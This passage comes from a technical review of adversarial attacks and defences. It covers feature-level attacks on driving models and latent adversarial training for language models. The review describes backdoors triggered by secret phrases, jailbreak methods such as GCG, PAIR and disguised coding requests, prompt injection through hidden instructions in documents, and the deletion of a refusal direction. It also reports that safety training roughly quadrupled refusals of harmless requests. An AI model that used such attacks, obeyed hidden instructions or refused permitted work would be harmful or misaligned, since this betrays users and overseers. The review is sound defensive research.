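The method succeeded on one more request for each of two commercial models and on no more for the third. On one of the adapter-based models, the early-layer part of the method alone raised success only from 53% to 55%. The part that weakens fine-grained patterns raised it to 59%, and the two together raised it to 64%. Broadening early features may help, but it is not the main source of the improvement.

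### Another model or another input?

Transfer to another model is easy to confuse with reuse on another input. Researchers call a perturbation universal if it works on many inputs, even if it works on only one model. Gupta and colleagues' block of embeddings, for example, worked on prompts that they had not used to optimise it but failed on independently developed models. By contrast, the noise that ILA computes for one image can fool several models.

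In attacks on shared caches, some directions carried over to new questions in LatentMAS, while noise optimised for one question had little effect on the next in another system. Neither result measures transfer to a different model.

In UniAD, even reusing noise on another input is awkward at some interfaces, because the shape of the noise on the tracking features depends on how many road users the tracker finds. An attacker could add the same 256 numbers to every road user's features, but this is weaker than choosing the noise for each one separately.

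### Transfer between driving models

No published study appears to have transferred a full module-wise attack from one driving model to another. *RobustE2E* attacked both UniAD and ST-P3 but computed separate noise for each. Zhang and colleagues used module-wise noise to train more robust driving models, but in their black-box tests they added noise only to the images.

Other studies of driving models have also tested only changes to the image. *UniAda* reports that its own attack and its two closest competitors transfer weakly from CILRS to CILR. Bouzidi and colleagues found partial transfer within a family of planners and almost none between families.

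Visible patches transferred better in two other studies. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested patches on three driving models and measured transfer on a scale where a patch scores 1 against the model it was made for. The average transfer rate was 0.815 at a crosswalk and 0.833 on a highway. Patches generally transferred better between the two models with CLIP image encoders than to or from the third, which has a different encoder.

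In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a patch built on one driving model scored 100% on one of two success measures when tested on close variants of that model. On the other, it did about as well as an attack with access to the target's weights. The variants had the same type of image backbone as the original, so the test is more like attacking a model after a software update than attacking an unfamiliar one.

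*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) tested whether attacks transfer between models with different tasks. It took images designed to mislead a map-building model and fed them to VAD, an end-to-end driving model whose weights the attacker did not know. Three very different attacks that aimed to insert a false road boundary each moved VAD's planned path by about 0.44 to 0.45 metres. Such similar results may reflect VAD's general sensitivity to altered images more than the transfer of a particular attack.

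A module-wise transfer test would be simplest between two copies of UniAD trained from different random seeds. Their features would have the same number of channels, and rows for the same road users could be matched. Researchers could then transfer the image noise, the feature noise and both together to see which still work. Evidence from classifiers suggests that only the image noise would transfer. If both copies had been fine-tuned from the same public weights, the feature noise might transfer too.

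## Which defences work at an interface?

The module-wise attack can also generate training data. In September 2024, Zhang and colleagues used it in module-wise adaptive adversarial training (MA2T), a defence for driving models. They fine-tune a trained model while PGD adds noise to the camera images and at every interface. In UniAD, the noise enters at the same five places as in the attack.

For each training batch, PGD first takes five steps, adjusting the noise to raise the sum of all the task losses while the model stays fixed. The training step then holds the noise fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to lower a weighted sum of the same losses.

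For UniAD, the L-infinity budget is 0.8 for the images and 0.1 for each of the four feature tensors. Zhang and colleagues chose these values by trial because both larger and smaller budgets gave a weaker defence. One pass through the data took a day on eight 80 GB graphics processors, and the team settled on three passes because further ones added little. UniAD's planning error under image-level PGD was 2.43 metres before the training, 2.11 after one pass, 1.72 after three and 1.68 after five.

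### How the loss weights change

The five losses fall at different speeds during training, so MA2T shifts weight towards those that lag. Every 100 batches, it divides each module's latest loss by the previous one to get a ratio R_j, then computes

γ_j = exp((R_j − R̄) / σ), α_j = N · γ_j / Σγ_k, new W_j = 0.2 · old W_j + 0.8 · α_j,

where R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratios, and N is the number of modules.

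Suppose three modules each have a weight of 1. The mapping loss has just fallen by 20%, the tracking loss by 10%, and the planning loss not at all.

| Module | R | γ | α | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Tracking | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Planning | 1.0 | 3.40 | 2.17 | 1.94 |

Planning now counts more than five times as much as mapping. Ratios of 0.998, 0.999 and 1.000 would give the same weights, because dividing by σ removes the size of the differences.

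The published rule should therefore produce large swings in the weights, but Zhang and colleagues report weights that stayed close to 1, such as 1.023 for planning and 0.981 for mapping. Their code may differ from the formula, or the reported weights may be averages. Their pseudocode also inverts the ratio, which would favour the loss that is falling fastest.

The adaptive weights seem to help only a little. Removing them raised UniAD's planning error under PGD from 1.23 to 1.31 metres. The 1.23 figure is puzzling because the main results give 1.72 for what appears to be the same test.

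### Results on UniAD and VAD

Zhang and colleagues also trained VAD, another end-to-end driving model, and compared MA2T with four kinds of adversarial training that use only image noise. The table gives the planning error in metres, and "best rival" is the lowest error among those four methods. All the attacks add noise only to the images.

| Attack | UniAD, undefended | Best rival | MA2T | VAD, undefended | Best rival | MA2T |
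|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| MI-FGSM | 2.47 | 2.06 | 1.70 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| PGD, L-infinity | 2.43 | 1.99 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| PGD, L2 | 1.62 | 1.63 | 1.52 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.15 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.24 |

On UniAD, the defence removed about half of the extra error that PGD caused, but it added 0.20 metres to the error on clean images. It beat the four other methods against every attack except single-step FGSM, where all four did better than it.

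The results for VAD are much less convincing. MA2T lowered the planning error under attack by 0.02 to 0.11 metres but raised it on clean images by 0.35 metres. Defended VAD also had a lower planning error under two of the attacks (0.94 and 0.89 metres) than on clean images (1.08 metres). The attacks raise the summed loss, so they could reduce the planning error by accident, but a reduction this large is unlikely.

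The clean error reported for defended VAD looks wrong in light of the black-box tests. Under noise built on UniAD, defended VAD had an error of only 0.72 metres, a third below its reported clean error. The four rival versions of VAD show no such gap. If the true clean error is closer to 0.7 metres, the defence barely increases VAD's error in ordinary driving, but the gains under attack are still small.

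In those black-box tests, the attacker built image noise on one model and used it on another.

| Noise built on | UniAD, undefended | UniAD, MA2T | VAD, undefended | VAD, MA2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model, same architecture | 1.93 | 1.61 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Adversarially trained model, same architecture | 2.23 | 1.69 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Undefended model, other architecture | 2.12 | 1.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

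Zhang and colleagues describe noise built on the other architecture as the weakest of the three. That holds for VAD, but noise built on VAD harmed undefended UniAD more than noise built on UniAD did.

They also tested both models in the CARLA driving simulator, adding a single precomputed noise pattern to the camera images. UniAD's driving score fell only from 39.4 to 37.9, so the defence had little to recover. With MA2T, UniAD scored 38.9 under attack. VAD's score fell from 37.7 to 25.6. The defended VAD scored 35.4 according to their results table but 26.9 according to their text, so the recovery was either almost complete or very small. They don't report how the defended models drive without an attack.

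### Where the training noise helps most

To find out where noise mattered most, Zhang and colleagues trained UniAD with noise at only one place, or at every place but one, and then attacked it with image-level PGD. Adding noise at more places gave a better defence. Noise between tracking and motion was the most effective at a single place, and omitting it weakened the defence most. They conclude that this interface is important and fragile, which agrees with the ranking in *RobustE2E*.

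A second experiment in the same paper gives a different order. It sets one noise budget at a time to zero and keeps the others.

| Noise left out | Planning error under PGD (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.72 |
| Images | 2.17 |
| Motion to planning | 2.13 |
| Tracking to motion | 2.11 |
| Map to motion | 1.98 |
| Motion to occupancy | 1.93 |

The results of the first three omissions are too close to rank. Both experiments also tested the finished model with image noise only, so they measure where adding noise during training helps, which may not be where an attacker's noise does the most harm.

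In another test, Zhang and colleagues froze one module's parameters during training. Freezing the tracking module made little difference and sometimes helped, but freezing the planner weakened the model considerably. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from later modules learning to cope with bad features.

### Three attacks on the defended model

The most important tests for interfaces let the attacker write to them. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.2 at each of the five places and five PGD steps. They used three objectives: the summed loss, the loss of the nearest task for each block of noise, and the planning loss alone.

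Attacks that followed the planning loss did the most damage, and those that followed the nearest-task losses did the least. This suggests that an attacker who only wants a bad plan should ignore the other tasks, a question *RobustE2E* had left open. For defence, however, training on noise that followed only the planning loss produced a less robust model than training on noise that followed the summed loss.

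MA2T lowered UniAD's error under the planning attack by 3.49 metres, or 58%. That implies a fall from about 6.0 to 2.5 metres, so the defended model still plans slightly worse under this attack than the undefended model does under image-level PGD. For VAD, the paper reports a reduction of 0.54 metres under the summed-loss attack.

The attack's feature budget is twice the one used in training, which makes the test harder than the training conditions. But the attack uses the same kind of noise and the same number of steps, so an attacker who searches for longer or makes a different kind of change might do better.

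### From hidden-layer noise to latent adversarial training

Researchers trained image classifiers on hidden-layer noise before anyone applied the idea to driving pipelines. Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to two methods. In 2018, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues perturbed hidden layers using gradients from the previous batch, and in 2021, Liu and colleagues computed the noise within the same batch. Kumari and colleagues' latent training, described earlier, is part of the same line of work.

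Some common training methods also alter hidden features without an adversary. Dropout, for example, sets randomly chosen features to zero. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) shows that such methods can all be written as adding noise δ to a layer's features, whereas adversarial methods choose δ to do harm.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied the idea to language models as well as image classifiers. With G and H again standing for the parts of the network before and after the noise, latent adversarial training solves

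min over the parameters of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(H(G(x) + δ), y).

Casper and colleagues want to fix failures whose triggering inputs nobody can find, and they do not expect anyone to write to the model's hidden states. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. A developer has almost no chance of guessing the phrase. But the phrase works by putting the model into a certain internal state, and PGD may be able to reach a similar state directly. Training the later layers to behave well in that state can remove the backdoor, even if the developer never learns the phrase.

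The first results for latent training were mixed. In an ImageNet classifier, it improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under 18 unfamiliar attacks by 68% more than training on pixel noise did. In a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%. When Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B, latent training removed them better than training with noise on the token embeddings did with one dataset, but worse with another. Every method made the backdoors stronger under some settings. They also adjusted the noise budget to each neuron's natural range, which a fair comparison between layers would seem to require, but found no clear difference.

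Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used noise that pushes the model towards a specific harmful answer instead of away from the right one. They tested this on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. In one, the average safety score with the secret phrase present was −6.95. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to −1.27, and adding latent noise raised it to 2.78. The training used neither the phrase nor the model's response to it, but did use examples of harmful text. This is the best evidence for the argument, although it covers only cases where the developer already knows roughly what the failure looks like.

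The method also takes much less compute than searching for harmful text during training. R2D2, which does such a search, needed over 700 times as many passes through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues added noise to the embeddings and four hidden layers of Llama-3-8B during refusal training. PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, then succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% after ordinary refusal training.

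### Later tests on language models

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested targeted latent training on three models. The table gives a score for harmful answers (lower is safer) under GCG, a text-search attack, and CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a coding task. The last columns show how often each model refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

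| Model | GCG, before | After | CodeChameleon, before | After | Wrong refusals, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.9 | 6.9 | 23.3 | 19.9 | 5.6% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.8 | 4.5 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 10.0% | 38.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3 | 9.7 | 25.9 | 22.8 | 1.2% | 4.7% |

The training worked well against GCG but barely helped against disguised requests, and it roughly quadrupled wrong refusals. Chen and colleagues blame the noise, which is always aimed at a fixed harmful answer and so covers only one kind of failure. Their own version optimises 64 directions at once and rewards them for moving a later layer's features in different ways. It lowered the CodeChameleon score to between 6.3 and 8.9. They acknowledge that any added noise still explores only states near those the training prompts produce.

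Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model which resists an elaborate optimised prompt may still comply when someone translates the request or rewrites it in the past tense. Such prompts are ordinary language, but they may lie far from anything in the training set, and small noise around the training prompts doesn't cover them.

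### Training against states that no input can produce

Casper and colleagues note that real inputs cannot produce every hidden state. They count this as an advantage, because a model that withstands a wider set of states should also withstand those that unknown inputs produce. The objection is that training on impossible states may waste effort and damage the model's normal behaviour.

In the earlier example of two copied readings, a and b, suppose a later unit computes ReLU(a − b). On real inputs the copies are equal, so the unit outputs zero and its outgoing weights have no effect. Noise that makes a larger than b activates the unit, and training then changes the model to suppress an error that no real input could cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such units hidden pathways and warns that they can mislead researchers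 who edit a model's internal state to learn how it works.

Casper and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by clipping the noisy features to the range found in the current batch. Clipping rules out extreme values but still allows impossible combinations, such as two copies of the same feature with different values.

Theory offers some support for adversarial training on embeddings. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer and derives a bound on its error under attacks in the original input space. The bound falls as the embedding noise used in training grows. Practical results are less encouraging. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to ignore instructions hidden in documents. When they trained on a fixed set of text attacks, hidden instructions succeeded 1.8%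 of the time. When they trained on optimised embeddings instead, the rate was between 2.2% and 7.0% across six set-ups. One of the two set-ups that reached 2.2% scored 25.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 46.7% for the model trained on fixed text. They returned to text attacks, partly because a real attacker sends text.

How much the objection matters therefore depends on the attacker. Only an attacker who can write to an interface can create a state that no input to the pipeline can produce, and defending against that attacker requires training that covers such states.

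Latent adversarial training may protect only against the kind of change used in training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* tested three versions of Llama-2-7B by deleting from their hidden states the direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests. This is a different kind of change from the small perturbations used in latent training. After the deletion, the model with latent training refused 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the standard model and 38.1% for one trained on embedding noise. Latent training had concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in two directions, which probably made the difference easier to delete.

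### Which attacker does each defence stop?

Defences at an interface work against different attackers, so their success rates are hard to compare. The table shows which attackers each defence can stop, and it includes the defences from earlier sections.

| Defence | Can stop | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training on image or feature noise | An attacker limited to small changes, at the places the training covered | Large changes, and edits unlike the training noise |
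| Compressing the features | An outsider who adds small noise on a network link | Noise in the image, and larger noise on the link |
| Robust fusion | A minority of malicious senders | A malicious majority, or a false report about something only one sender can see |
| Anomaly detection | Anyone whose changes look unusual to the detector | Changes tuned to look normal |
| Authentication | An outsider who alters or forges messages | A compromised sender with a valid key, and anyone who works through the sensors |

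The right defence depends on who can reach the interface. On a split-computing link, the likely attacker is an outsider, whom authentication blocks completely with little overhead. Cars that share features also need robust fusion or a detector, because a malicious participant can sign a false feature map. For UniAD, whose modules share one program's memory, MA2T is mainly useful against attacks through the camera.

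Robust training protects only against noise up to a certain size, and an attacker with write access can exceed that size unless a detector stops them. In the earlier linear example, interface noise moves the output by at most ε_z‖w‖₁. A detector that rejects large changes lowers ε_z, and training on feature noise lowers ‖w‖₁, so the two should work better together than either alone. None of the studies discussed here has tested that combination at an interface.

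### What happens when the attacker knows the defence

A defence can look strong because nobody has designed an attack against it. Adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it, have overturned many published results for image classifiers.

Chen, Peng and colleagues collected results on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which a language-model agent reads emails, documents and other data that may contain hidden instructions. The attacks were adaptive searches, and in the tests they ran themselves, the attacker could try up to 800 versions of each instruction. An attack on a task counted as successful if any version worked.

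| Model | Defence | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six add-on defences, such as detectors and filters | 83% to 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Meta-SecAlign, trained on fixed text attacks | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecPO, trained on searched text attacks | 8.8% |

The Meta-SecAlign paper reported success rates below 10% for fixed attacks. SecPO instead generates new attacks on the model throughout training, with up to 240 attempts per example, and also changes the training loss. Each change helped in separate tests on a smaller model. These defences protect the text input, not an interface. The Gemini and Qwen rows aren't directly comparable, but the two Qwen rows show how much a model can gain from training on strong attacks of the kind it will face.

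Interface defences have faced fewer adaptive tests, and the results have been poor. An optimised attack got past the filter for oversized caches, and a retrained sending model got past the correction for translated caches. The studies of CP-Guard+ and GLST included no adaptive tests. MA2T has done better, but its toughest published test used only five gradient steps.
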